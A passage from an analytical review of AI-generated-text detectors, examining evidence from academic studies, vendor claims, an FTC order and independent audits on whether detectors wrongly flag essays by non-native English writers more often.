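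They then used logistic regression to predict each detector's errors from the four attributes plus the essay's length and perplexity. With the other factors held constant, ten detectors flagged learners significantly more often, two flagged them significantly less often, and four showed no significant difference. The table gives the raw gaps for ten of the detectors. Stowe and colleagues call these gaps differences in mean score, but they appear to be differences in the share of essays flagged. AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

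| Detector | AUROC | Raw gap: learners minus others, in points | Flagged more often after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 0.994 | 0.1 | Learners |
| Glimpse | 0.948 | 4.7 | Learners |
| Binoculars | 0.907 | 1.0 | Learners |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 0.829 | 1.9 | No significant difference |
| BiScope (Essay) | 0.805 | 1.6 | Learners |
| Fast-DetectGPT (Falcon) | 0.708 | −0.3 | Others |
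| Ghostbuster | 0.667 | 14.3 | Learners |
| DeTeCtive (MAGE) | 0.477 | 18.0 | Learners |
| BiScope (Creative) | 0.362 | 0.9 | Others |
| ZipPy | 0.262 | 13.5 | Learners |

In a sample this large, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant; Desklib's raw gap is a tenth of a percentage point. Stowe and colleagues therefore also estimate how much of each regression's explanatory power comes from learner status, and treat anything above 5% as meaningful. Only four detectors show an effect that is both significant and meaningful by this measure: Ghostbuster, ZipPy, BiScope (Essay) and DeTeCtive (MAGE). Two of those do worse than chance at telling human essays from AI ones, which makes them unsuitable for schools regardless of how they treat learners.

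If detectors flag learners because their writing has low perplexity, adjusting for perplexity removes that disadvantage from the results. The raw gap is closer to what a pupil experiences. RADAR, another of the 16 detectors, flagged learners 0.6 points less often than other pupils, but after adjustment learner status made a flag more likely.

A further problem is that Stowe and colleagues combined three collections of essays, one of which, ELLIPSE, contains only essays by learners. It had 6,482 essays before the team removed duplicates and incomplete records, so it could account for more than half of the learners in the final sample. Any difference between ELLIPSE and the other collections in topics, instructions or transcription would look like an effect of being a learner. The regression adjusts for length and perplexity but not for the collection an essay came from.

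Basu and colleagues avoid that problem by taking all their learner comparisons from a single collection, ASAP 2.0, one of the three that Stowe and colleagues used. They work at Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly, which offers an AI-text detector. They ran four open detectors at their default settings. Desklib flagged 23% of the learners' essays and 15% of the others, while RADAR flagged 37% and 35%.

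Basu and colleagues' results for the other two detectors, E5 and ZipPy, are hard to use because two sets of figures conflict. On the human essays, both detectors appear to flag learners more often, by 4 and 6 points. But the precision and recall reported for the AI versions of the same essays imply that both flagged learners less often, so one set must be wrong. In both sets, E5 and ZipPy at their default settings flag well over half of all the human essays.

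### Race, income, dialect and age

English learners in American schools differ from their classmates in more than language, and the gap in how often detectors flag the two groups is not the same for all learners. Stowe and colleagues divided the students into 16 groups by gender, race, English-learner status and income. By their count, seven detectors flagged non-White learners significantly more often than the rest of the sample, while only one flagged White learners significantly more often. For three of the seven, the difference was significant only among boys. The researchers conclude that race and gender play a substantial role.

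That conclusion is probably too strong. There were 9,443 essays by non-White learners and only 1,221 by White learners, so a gap of the same size could easily be statistically significant for the first group and not the second. DeTeCtive (MAGE) was the only detector that flagged any group of White learners significantly more often. It flagged White learner boys from poorer families 10 points more often, and the non-White learner groups 15 or 16 points more often. The gap is larger for the non-White groups, but by much less than the count of seven detectors to one suggests. The seven also seem to include Binoculars, whose only significant difference among non-White learners was that it flagged some of them less often.

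When essays were grouped by race alone, most detectors flagged those by Asian and Pacific Islander pupils more often than average and those by Black pupils less often. Basu and colleagues found the same order with Desklib, which flagged 18% of essays by Asian and Pacific Islander pupils, 14% of those by White pupils and 13% of those by Black pupils. Desklib also flagged 35% of essays by American Indian pupils, but from a sample of only 184.

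After adjustment, eight of the detectors that Stowe and colleagues tested flagged better-off pupils more often, and five flagged poorer pupils more often. Many English learners come from poorer families, so a comparison that ignores income could hide part of a language gap or exaggerate it, depending on the detector.

People given the same task showed no significant bias, but they did only about as well as guessing. Three annotators with experience of deepfake detection each judged a few hundred essays from a set that was half AI-generated, and they scored between 45% and 53%. With samples that small, the test could have missed even a fairly large bias.

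The dialect results in BAID come from text messages and social media posts. Desklib flagged 80% of posts in African American Vernacular English, 74% of messages in Singlish (the everyday English of Singapore) and 65% of texts in Standard American English. The differences are large, but the 65% rate for the standard dialect already makes Desklib unusable on texts this short. RADAR's dialect figures cannot be right, because its precision and recall for Standard American English imply that it misclassified more AI texts than the benchmark contains.

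Flag rates differed more by age than by learner status. On posts from an old collection of blogs, Desklib flagged 8% of those by teenagers, 12% by people in their twenties, 14% by people in their thirties and 20% by people in their forties. Perhaps older bloggers wrote more carefully, which would fit the ICNALE pattern of more polished writers being more likely to be flagged.

### Why the results differ

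Different thresholds explain most of the contradiction over Desklib, which had a gap of 8 points in one study and almost none in the other, even though the studies shared some essays. The 8-point gap, between rates of 15% and 23%, corresponds to a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations if scores follow normal curves. At Stowe and colleagues' stricter threshold, that shift would produce a gap of about two points. They found a smaller gap, but real scores don't follow normal curves, and the two teams may have used different versions of the detector.

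More accurate detectors also tend to have smaller gaps. Across 16 detectors, Stowe and colleagues found a correlation of −0.49 between AUROC and how well the pupils' attributes, together with length and perplexity, predicted errors. With so few detectors, this correlation is just short of statistical significance, and Glimpse, the second most accurate, still had a gap of almost 5 points. But there is good reason to expect the pattern, because when a detector gives AI texts much higher scores than any human texts, its users can set a threshold that hardly any writers reach, whatever their first language. The ETS detectors probably separated AI and human texts this well.

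Training the same method on different data can change the direction of the gap. BiScope comes in four versions that differ only in their training texts. After adjustment, the version trained on essays flagged learners more often, the one trained on creative writing flagged them less often, and the ones trained on Yelp reviews and scientific papers showed no significant difference. DeTeCtive's raw gap was 18 points when the detector was trained on one benchmark and slightly reversed when it was trained on another. Knowing a detector's method is therefore not enough to predict which writers it will treat unfairly.

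Length also affects accuracy, and Hao notes a sharp drop on short answers. In BAID, ZipPy flagged around 80% of human school essays but only 1% or 2% of short messages. It classifies a text by how well it compresses alongside a sample of AI writing, and a short message contains little to compress. If learners write shorter essays than their classmates, a detector like this will treat them differently because of length rather than grammar or vocabulary. Stowe and colleagues adjusted for length, but neither Li and Wan nor Basu and colleagues did.

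None of these explanations accounts for the Binoculars results. It flagged native speakers far more often than learners in ICNALE, but slightly less often in American schools. The method was the same, and changing the threshold alone would not reverse the order if the scores had distributions of the same shape. The more likely cause is that the native speakers differed between the two tests. ICNALE's native speakers wrote fluent answers to easy questions, while those in American schools are children, whose spelling and grammar can be as unpredictable as a learner's. Knowing that a writer is a native speaker is therefore little help in judging how predictable the essay will be to a language model.

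*Amplifying, Not Learning* offers a mechanism that would fit both results.

This 2026 paper argues that detectors mostly measure how typical a text is, meaning how closely it matches a language model's predictions, and that trained classifiers largely pick up the same signal as zero-shot methods. As evidence, it reports that a simple classifier reading the internal state of an unchanged language model matched or beat Binoculars in 18 of 20 settings. If the argument is right, detectors flag whichever group writes more typical English on a given task, so they have no fixed bias against learners. The flagged group could be TOEFL candidates in one comparison and native speakers in another.

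Some results remain unexplained. Stowe and colleagues ran Fast-DetectGPT with two different scoring models, and after adjustment one version flagged learners less often while the other showed no significant difference. Typicality alone doesn't explain the difference, unless the two models assign quite different probabilities to schoolchildren's English. It is also unclear why so many detectors flag Asian and Pacific Islander pupils more often, since the group includes both recent arrivals and native speakers.

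Writing conditions could explain part of any of these gaps. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, had language models write Russian texts on 45 tasks and changed only how the instructions were worded. Scores shifted on all four measures of machine-likeness, three in one direction and one in the other. The experiment didn't test people, so it doesn't show that exam instructions affect their writing in the same way. But a learner practising for an exam and a classmate writing freely differ in their instructions as well as their English, and none of the four studies had both kinds of writer do the same task under both sets of conditions.

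## Tests of commercial detectors

Most schools and universities buy a detector, but the larger studies of learners' essays tested detectors that anyone can download. Stowe and colleagues tested 16 detectors and Park and colleagues tested 13, none of them commercial. Most of the evidence on how Turnitin, GPTZero, Pangram and Copyleaks perform on non-native writers' text therefore comes from the companies that sell them.

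All four report false positive rates for learners below 1.5%, compared with an average of 61% in the 2023 experiment. The rate has probably fallen a long way, at least for school essays and exam answers of a few hundred words. They offer much less evidence for short texts and university coursework.

### Turnitin's study of English learners

Turnitin, whose software is built into the online course systems of some 16,000 institutions, launched its AI-text detector in April 2023. The Markup reported that an instructor named Hahn noticed that spring that the detector was much more likely to flag international students. It labelled more than 90% of one student's paper as AI-generated, and the student immediately produced drafts and highlighted sources. It also flagged most of a paper whose outline and drafts Hahn had worked on with its writer.

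Turnitin responded in October with a study by Adamson, one of its own scientists. *Turnitin's AI detector shows no statistically significant bias against English Language Learners* used human-written texts from three public collections: ASAP (essays from American schools), ICNALE, and PELIC (learners' writing from the University of Pittsburgh). Adamson split both learners' and native writers' texts into those of at least 300 words and those of 150 to 300, and sampled up to 2,000 texts for each of the four groups. Adamson says Turnitin had not trained the detector on any of these collections.

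Adamson's article shows the results for longer texts only in a chart. Turnitin (2024) later published the numbers in a white paper, along with a second test of the version that replaced the original.

| Version | In use from | FPR, learners | FPR, native writers | FPR, 719,877 student papers from before 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIW-1 | April 2023 | 1.35% | 1.30% | 0.70% |
| AIW-2 | December 2023 | 0.86% | 0.87% | 0.51% |

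Turnitin counts a paper as flagged only if its model labels more than 20% of the sentences as AI-generated. These figures therefore don't count a human-written paper with a score of 15% as a false positive, even if a teacher would treat that score as evidence of AI use. Both groups also had higher false positive rates than student papers in general, so the type of essay may matter more than the writer's first language.

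Adamson gives no rates for texts under 300 words, but reports that the gap between learners and native writers was greater for these texts and that the false positive rate was significantly above Turnitin's target of 1%. Adamson uses "significantly" only for the comparison with the target, although *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes the gap between the two groups as significant.

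Turnitin does not score submissions under 300 words, so its customers never see those errors. The study provides little evidence about the 2023 result because, according to Adamson, the TOEFL essays were all under 150 words, too short even for the study's group of short texts.

### What "no significant difference" can rule out

A difference is not statistically significant if chance alone could easily have produced one as large. The true difference may still be above zero, and almost any two groups will show no significant difference if the study is small enough. The interpretation of such a result therefore depends on how large a difference the study could have missed.

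Adamson's chart marks 95% confidence intervals without giving their values, but they can be estimated from the published rates. If each group had the full 2,000 texts, there were 27 false positives among learners (1.35%) and 26 among native writers (1.30%). The intervals would then be about 0.9% to 2.0% for learners and 0.9% to 1.9% for native writers. The interval for the difference would run from a rate 0.7 percentage points lower for learners to one 0.8 points higher.

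This easily rules out a gap as large as the one in 2023, or the gap between 1% and 6% in the invented example. But the detector could still flag learners one and a half times as often as native writers. If the true rates were 2% for learners and 1.3% for native writers, a study of this size would find no significant difference more than half the time.

When errors are rare, a study needs large samples to compare error rates between groups. The table gives the approximate number of essays needed from each group for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the conventional 5% cutoff.

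| True FPR, native writers | True FPR, learners | Essays needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 210 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,750 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

Showing that two rates are practically equal takes a different test. The researcher sets a margin in advance, the largest gap that would be too small to matter, and then checks that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. Turnitin's study would pass with a margin of one percentage point. With a margin of half a point and true rates of 1% in both groups, a study would need about 6,800 essays per group for an 80% chance of passing. That figure assumes independent essays, but ICNALE has two by each writer, so the real requirement is somewhat higher.

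Turnitin's test of AIW-2 used about 9,000 documents and found almost identical rates, which narrows the range a little. But adding more essays of the same kind doesn't test how the detector performs on other kinds of writing. Adamson writes that most of the learners' texts were short persuasive or informative tasks, similar to secondary-school essays, and that there was no comparable public collection of full-length university papers, which is what Hahn's students were writing. A handful of cases from one instructor is weak evidence of bias, but the study doesn't refute it.

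### Claims by Copyleaks, Pangram and GPTZero

Other vendors report even lower rates. The figures below come from Copyleaks' *AI Detector Accuracy for Non-Native English Content*, Emi's *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?* (2025), and GPTZero's page on its version 5.0.

| Vendor and date | Learners' texts | False positives | Rate | Did the vendor train on the same texts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
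| Copyleaks, August 2024 | 7,482 | 12 | 0.16% | Not stated |
| Pangram, April 2025 | 25,021 | 8 | 0.03% | No |
| GPTZero 5.0, November 2026 (PERSUADE 2.0) | 914 | 0 | 0% | No |
| GPTZero 5.0, November 2026 (five other collections) | 13,461 | 0 | 0% | Not stated |

An overall error rate can hide considerable variation between collections of writing, so a company that tested only one collection could report a perfect score that doesn't hold for others. Copyleaks flagged none of 3,911 essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12, but it flagged 8 of 1,455 texts (0.55%) in another collection of learners' writing.

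Pangram's 0.032% is statistically significantly higher than its general false positive rate of 0.01%, although Emi writes that it is "not significantly higher." At a rate of 0.01%, Pangram would flag two or three of the 25,021 texts, and the probability of it flagging eight or more by chance would be only about 0.4%. By Pangram's own figures, it seems to flag learners about three times as often as other writers, though that is still only about one text in 3,000. Some of the difference could come from the kind of text, because the 0.01% covers many other genres.

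The comparisons between vendors are less useful than they look because they use an outdated figure for Turnitin. Emi compares Pangram's rate for learners' texts of at least 300 words, 0.02%, with 1.4% for Turnitin, and GPTZero repeats the comparison in November 2026 to show that its own 0% is better than both. The 1.4% is for AIW-1, which Turnitin replaced in December 2023. Turnitin had published the lower rates for AIW-2 well before either comparison appeared.

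Copyleaks says an unnamed rival reported in August 2024 that its own detector had wrongly flagged 5.04% of 1,607 non-native texts, compared with about 2% of predominantly English texts. If Copyleaks describes this correctly, at least one commercial detector still had a sizeable gap in false-positive rates more than a year after the Stanford experiment.

None of the three vendors reports its false positive rates for learners alongside the share of AI-generated essays it caught on the same assignments, so a high threshold could explain some of the low rates. Turnitin does report detection rates from other test sets. AIW-1 caught 39.7% of documents written by GPT-4, and AIW-2 caught 76.8%, so AIW-2 improved on both false positives and missed AI text.

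### Retesting the 91 TOEFL essays

Two vendors have tested their detectors on the 91 TOEFL essays from the Stanford study. GPTZero's false positives fell from seven in October 2023 to none with version 5.0. Pangram reported none in July 2024 and again in April 2025. Emi and Spero state that they kept the essays out of Pangram's training data. GPTZero says the same of its PERSUADE test essays but not of the TOEFL essays, though that omission doesn't show that it trained on them.

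A network trained on an essay labelled "human" can learn to recognise that particular essay. A detector trained on the 91 essays could therefore score perfectly on them and still flag many new essays by the same writers. Its score would be almost no guide to how it handles unfamiliar writing.

Holding the essays out of training doesn't remove the problem entirely. Suppose a company builds ten versions of a detector that each wrongly flag 2% of new TOEFL essays. Any one version has a 16% chance of flagging none of the 91. If the versions make their errors independently, at least one has an 82% chance of getting a perfect score, and the company may well release that one. Real versions share many of their errors, so the effect would be smaller, but it grows each time developers consult the same public essays. Emi says that Pangram uses its large evaluations to find failures and then looks for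 training data to fix them. This is a sensible way to improve a detector, but it makes the next score on the same collections less independent. Pangram's false positive rate on ICNALE fell from 0.09% in 2024 to 0.018% in 2025, or from five essays to one.

As with the 88 American essays, a detector that wrongly flags none of the 91 essays could still have a false positive rate of 3%, and Emi makes a similar point about sample size. GPTZero's result of zero false positives in 914 essays is more informative, because it puts the upper limit on the rate at about 0.3%. But those essays come from the test portion of PERSUADE 2.0, and GPTZero apparently trained on other essays from the same collection, so the result doesn't show how it would do on an assignment that wasn't in its training data.

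### The Workado order

AI-text detectors can be much less accurate than advertised. In April 2025 the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), proposed an order against Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI, over its AI Content Detector. Workado had advertised the detector as 98% accurate. In independent testing, it was 53% accurate on general-purpose content, according to the FTC's complaint as quoted in Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Workado Settles with FTC over Alleged Misrepresentations of AI Accuracy* (2025). Guessing would score 50% on a test set that is half human and half AI text.

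The alleged cause was distribution shift. According to the FTC, the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing, although Workado claimed to have developed the detector on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

The FTC commissioners approved the final order 3–0, on 28 August 2025 according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado may make claims about how well its detectors work only if the claims are not misleading and it already has competent and reliable evidence for them. It must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and file compliance reports after one year and then annually for the next three. The order binds only Workado and concerns accuracy in general. The FTC did not allege bias against non-native writers.

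### An audit of four detectors

The most detailed outside audit is *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), by Jabarian and Imas, two economists at the University of Chicago. They tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.AI and OpenAI's old RoBERTa-based detector on 1,992 human passages written before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. For each passage, four language models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) wrote a counterpart of similar length and content.

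Jabarian and Imas also compare the detectors at fixed maximum false positive rates, which they call policy caps. Each range in the table runs from the language model whose text the detector caught least often to the one whose text it caught most often.

| Detector | FPR at threshold 0.5 | Detection rate at 0.5 | Detection rate with FPR capped at 0.5% | Detection rate with FPR capped at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
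| Pangram | 0.00% | 97.3% to 98.7% | 99.7% to 99.9% | 99.7% or more |
| GPTZero | 0.71% | 97.1% to 99.8% | 0% | 97.1% to 99.8% |
| Originality.AI | 0.11% | 62.7% to 97.3% | 77.0% to 99.2% | 86.3% to 99.6% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 98.2% to 99.5% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Capping false positives at 0.5% raised the detection rates of Pangram and Originality.AI, because both already had false positive rates below the cap at a detection threshold of 0.5, so their thresholds could be loosened. Pangram performed clearly best, and Jabarian and Imas conclude that only Pangram meets the 0.5% cap without losing its ability to detect AI text.

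GPTZero detected 0% of the AI text under that cap because of about 14 human passages. The cap allowed only nine false positives, and these passages scored as high as the AI passages did, so any threshold that cleared them would also have cleared all the AI text. With so few errors, GPTZero's actual false positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.2%. A slightly different sample, with nine or fewer such passages, would have raised its detection rate from 0% to at least 97%.

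It is odd that OpenAI's RoBERTa detector wrongly flagged 95% of human texts, because Dugan and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged only 6.59% at the same threshold of 0.5. Different texts could explain part of the gap, but the gap is so large that someone may have mixed up the detector's two output labels.

All the detectors performed worse on short passages. On Amazon reviews, which averaged about 80 words, and with thresholds tuned to the audit's own texts, the false positive rate was 2.4% for GPTZero, 1.7% for Originality.AI and 0.5% for Pangram. When the program StealthGPT rewrote the AI passages to disguise them, GPTZero missed between 26% and 77% of them, depending on the genre and the model, while Pangram missed at most 5%. Pangram's detection rates also depend on which models it has been exposed to. In *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026), it detected only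 34% of a newly released model's output.

The audit provides almost no evidence about non-native writers, because Jabarian and Imas didn't record anyone's first language and included no student essays. Half the passages come from English novels published before 2000. If 100 of the 1,992 passages were by non-native writers, GPTZero's overall false positive rate of 0.71% would be compatible with a rate in that group anywhere from zero to 14%, the figure if all 14 errors fell there. Pangram had no false positives, which is more reassuring, but with zero errors in 100 passages its true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

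The human passages also came from public datasets, such as Yelp reviews and Project Gutenberg books, that developers could have used for training, which may have helped Pangram win the test. Emi and Spero had raised the same concern about their competitors a year earlier, and collected some of their own test texts by hand for that reason.

### Outside tests on learners' writing

Very few independent tests of commercial detectors record which writers are non-native. The best one from 2025 and 2026 is a by-product of a study of university admissions, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026). The researchers obtained 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, submitted between 2020 and 2025. Each included five essays of 250 to 500 words. Applicants whose undergraduate university didn't teach in English had to submit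 scores from an English exam such as the TOEFL or IELTS.

Isley and colleagues found that GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from the three admissions cycles before applicants could have made much use of ChatGPT. If applications were spread evenly over the study's six cycles, those three included more than 18,000 essays. The researchers found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who took the TOEFL or IELTS. GPTZero gave them free access to its software, but the company is unlikely to have trained on the essays because they came from a university's private files.

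That makes this better evidence than any vendor's test on public essays. But Isley and colleagues mention the result in a footnote, without rates for each group, and they counted an essay as flagged only if GPTZero labelled it "AI written" with high confidence, its strictest verdict. Applicants to a competitive master's programme have also presumably reached the upper CEFR levels and can polish an essay for weeks, so the result may be different for a first-year student writing a reaction paper overnight.

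Journalists found higher error rates in 2024 on a similar kind of text. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* tested GPTZero and Copyleaks on 500 essays that applicants sent to Texas A&M University in the summer of 2022, which Businessweek obtained through a public records request. Each detector wrongly flagged 1% to 2% of the essays, or at least five. At the 0.16% error rate that Copyleaks reported for learners in August 2024, it would have flagged about one. The two tests used different essays and may have counted different verdicts as flags, but the higher rate is what one would expect if detectors do better on public collections than on writing their developers have never seen.

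*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports an outside test of Pangram 4 on a much larger sample. The detector flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period, or 0.01%, which matches the company's own figure. Many people write web pages in a second language, so a high error rate for non-native writers in general would probably have shown up. A problem confined to beginners might not have, since they write few web pages. The research group Epoch AI has also tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.AI at their default settings, but it divided the texts only into human writing and two kinds of AI writing, without separating native writers from learners.

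## The same document before and after editing

The studies so far compared texts by one group of writers with different texts by another, so topic and task varied along with first language. Subject alone can affect a detector's scores a good deal. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports a test on 642 published abstracts. Prose from outside science and engineering tended to get higher AI scores when it had longer words and more academic vocabulary, while technical text full of symbols scored lower. If a university's international students mostly study engineering and its domestic students mostly study history, a detector could treat the two groups differently for reasons unrelated to their first languages.

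Scoring the same document before and after someone edits the English keeps the author, topic, argument and data the same, so a change in score has to come from the edits. However, an editor corrects grammar, swaps words and reshapes sentences all at once, so the comparison can show that wording matters but not which aspect of it. The comparison also includes no text that a native speaker wrote from scratch, since a Korean chemist's paper keeps the chemist's structure and argument even after a native speaker edits it.

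### 135,389 edited documents

Park and colleagues applied this design to 135,389 documents that non-native writers submitted to Wordvice, a Korean editing company, between 2018 and 2025. Each document was paired with the version that a native-speaking editor sent back. Just over half came through the company's academic editing service and 38% through its admissions service, so the collection includes many application essays as well as research papers. Company policy allows editors to use AI tools to catch mechanical errors but not to rewrite text.

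In the median document, the editor's additions and deletions came to 17.5% of the original length. Sentences became slightly shorter and words slightly longer, and total length hardly changed.

The team ran both versions through 13 public detectors. They assumed that humans wrote every document from 2018 to 2022, so they counted any flag on those documents as a false positive. The assumption is reasonable because ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of that period. The team reports two conflicting sets of false positive rates for these years, and the table gives both for eight of the detectors.

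| Detector | First set: original | First set: edited | Second set: original | Second set: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% | 19.5% | 26.4% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% | 21.9% | 8.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% | 75.8% | 70.1% |
| RoBERTa (GPT-2) | 93.1% | 93.9% | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| DiVeye | 0.4% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| BiScope | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
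| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

After the same edits, Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ flagged more documents than before, while MAGE flagged less than half as many. Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ work from token probabilities, and a sentence is easier for a language model to predict once an editor has fixed its odd prepositions. MAGE is a classifier trained on human texts and the output of many language models. Those human texts may have been mostly fluent, which would make corrected prose resemble them more closely, but Park and colleagues didn't test this.

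Their second set covers all 104,752 documents from the period. They don't give a sample size for the first set or explain why it differs. The discrepancy is small for Fast-DetectGPT but 12.5 points for RADAR on the original documents, and for DiVeye it reverses the effect. Fast-DetectGPT and MAGE move in opposite directions in both sets, so that finding doesn't depend on which set is right.

### The amount of editing

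Scores changed more, on average, in documents that were edited more heavily, as we would expect if the edits caused the changes. Park and colleagues divided the documents into fifths by how much the editor had changed them. MAGE's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.032 in the least edited fifth and by 0.214 in the most edited. Fast-DetectGPT's score rose by 0.025 in the least edited fifth and by 0.055 in the most edited.

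These averages are poor predictors of how editing will change a single document's score. The amount of editing accounted for 4.1% of the variation in score changes with BiScope, the highest share for any detector, and only 0.1% with Fast-DetectGPT. Two documents that were edited equally heavily could easily have their scores change by different amounts or in opposite directions.

The results for the least edited documents are also hard to explain. Park and colleagues write that heavier editing amplified each detector's response without changing its direction, but for BiScope, Binoculars and the entropy detector, scores in the least edited fifth moved in the opposite direction from the rest. Binoculars' score rose by 0.028 in the least edited fifth and fell by 0.004 in the most edited fifth. Very light editing should barely change a document's score, so something other than editing probably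 affected these results. The team might have processed the original and edited files differently.

### One cutoff for 13 detectors

The 13 detectors produce different kinds of numbers. Park and colleagues converted each to a scale from 0 to 1, using a formula with constants set by hand, and then flagged every text that scored above 0.5. They didn't calibrate any detector on human academic writing, so the rates in the table mostly reflect where 0.5 falls on each detector's original scale.

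The log-likelihood detector flags text with an average log-probability above −5 per token, which is equivalent to a perplexity below about 148. Ordinary prose falls far below that cutoff. The human documents that Dugan and colleagues collected had a mean perplexity of 9 or 21, depending on the scoring model. The detector therefore flagged more than 99% of the manuscripts, as did the other three detectors that use simple token statistics.

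Fast-DetectGPT's formula puts the threshold at a raw score of zero, which is about where its developers found typical human text. A user who wanted few false positives would set it much higher. That would also change the measured effect of editing, because flag rates change only when documents cross the threshold. Park and colleagues argue that their paired comparisons don't depend on the threshold because the same rule applies to both versions of a document, but this isn't true of flag rates. If scores are normally distributed, the rise from 25.2% to 31.6% corresponds to a shift of about 0.19 standard deviations. With a threshold that flags 1% of originals, the same shift would raise the rate to only about 1.6%. The shift corresponding to MAGE's fall would lower a 1% rate to about 0.3%.

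The near-zero rates for Binoculars may be an artefact of the scoring formula. Binoculars treats a low ratio as a sign of machine writing, with a standard threshold of 0.901, but the formula in the paper gives higher AI scores to texts with higher ratios and flags only those above 1. The published figures don't show whether the team used this formula or just misprinted a sign. If the team used it, the originals' average score of 0.384 implies an average ratio of about 0.91, and the standard threshold could have flagged nearly half of them. If the sign is a misprint, the average ratio is about 1.09 and the manuscripts look safely human.

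### The RoBERTa result

OpenAI's RoBERTa detector flagged about 93% of the manuscripts, compared with 6.59% of the human texts in RAID at the same threshold. The gap remains unexplained. Detectors could flag academic writing by non-native authors more often, but hardly often enough to account for the difference.

A likelier cause is a mix-up over the detector's two outputs. A copy of its configuration file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, lists class 0 as "Fake" and class 1 as "Real". Programmers often use 1 for the thing they want to detect, so someone could easily mistake the second number for the probability of AI writing. WYHu had already asked which label meant generated text in a discussion page post titled *what does each LABEL represents?* If Park and colleagues swapped the two outputs, the true rate for the originals would be about 7%, very close to RAID's.

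Nobody has confirmed this, but if true, it would reverse every RoBERTa result in the study. Editing would lower the detector's false positive rate by one or two points instead of raising it, in line with the other two trained classifiers. Those classifiers' outputs are worth checking too, because Park and colleagues say only that all three outputs are probabilities and that they used them unchanged.

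### Documents written after ChatGPT

Park and colleagues also compared unedited documents from 2018 to 2022 with those from 2023 to 2025. RoBERTa's flag rate rose from 92.7% to 96.4%, MAGE's fell from 21.9% to 10.1%, and Fast-DetectGPT's barely changed, from 24.7% to 25.8%. Editing also had less effect in the later period, with the average drop in MAGE's score after editing shrinking from 0.130 to 0.031.

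They label the flags on the later documents false positives, but nobody knows which of those documents people wrote unaided. A researcher who has trouble with English is likely to use both ChatGPT and an editing company, and some surely used ChatGPT before sending their manuscript to an editor. A flag on such a manuscript could be correct. The later figures therefore show how often documents were flagged, but not how many of the flags were wrong, and a rise could mean more errors, more AI text or both.

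The fall in MAGE's rate is strange on any of these readings, because a working detector should flag more documents as AI use spreads. MAGE may be poor at detecting newer models' output. If the RoBERTa labels are reversed, the RoBERTa detector's rate also fell by about half, from 7.3% to 3.6%, which would make sense for software trained on text from 2019.

Wordvice's customers may have changed too. The collection has about 21,000 documents a year up to 2022 and about 10,000 a year afterwards. People who only wanted their grammar checked may have switched to a chatbot, leaving a different mix of writers and documents. Park and colleagues suggest that human writing has come to resemble the language that detectors associate with AI. They may be right, but this comparison can't separate that effect from changes in the customers or in their use of AI.

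### What the editing records leave out

The collection has no originals by native writers, so it can't show whether any detector flags non-native authors more often. It contains 3,531 pairs from a TOEFL writing service, almost forty times as many TOEFL texts as the 2023 experiment used, but Park and colleagues don't report separate results for them. They also didn't test any commercial detectors. Jeong, a co-author, works for Wordvice, which has a commercial interest in how detectors treat edited text. This is no reason to reject the figures, but outsiders have only the company's word that its editors followed the policy on AI.

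The study also lacks AI-generated documents, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, so it gives no detection rates.

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes how the Stanford team behind the TOEFL experiment had already tested the effect of editing on AI text. They asked ChatGPT to write college admission essays and then revise them in literary language. The highest detection rate among the seven detectors fell from 100% to 13%. When they asked for more technical language in scientific abstracts, the highest rate fell from 68% to 28%. AI wrote every version, so style alone must account for the change. Those were early detectors, and at least some newer ones are much less affected by rewriting.

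### Strict instructions and formatting

Kirichenko argues that some of the apparent difference between groups of writers could come from the conditions each group usually writes under. Kirichenko tested the effect of writing conditions using language models instead of people as the writers.

Four models wrote Russian texts on 45 tasks under three briefs: a neutral one, a strict editorial one, and one that told the model to avoid typical features of AI writing. Each model did almost every task twice under each brief, which produced 1,079 texts. Kirichenko then scored them with a style index, a trained classifier, a perplexity-type measure and a language model as judge.

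The main comparison, between the neutral brief and the one about avoiding AI features, has little to do with exams or coursework. The brief about avoiding AI features lowered the score on three measures and raised the judge's score. The strict editorial brief more closely resembles a TOEFL question or a journal template. Compared with the neutral brief, it raised the style index by 3.3 points out of 100 and the classifier's probability of AI by 5 percentage points. The perplexity-type measure showed no clear change. The judge's score rose slightly, but the rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

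This modestly supports the idea, but the index and the classifier use the same measured features, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Much of the index's rise also came from structural features such as headings and lists, and without those the index fell slightly.

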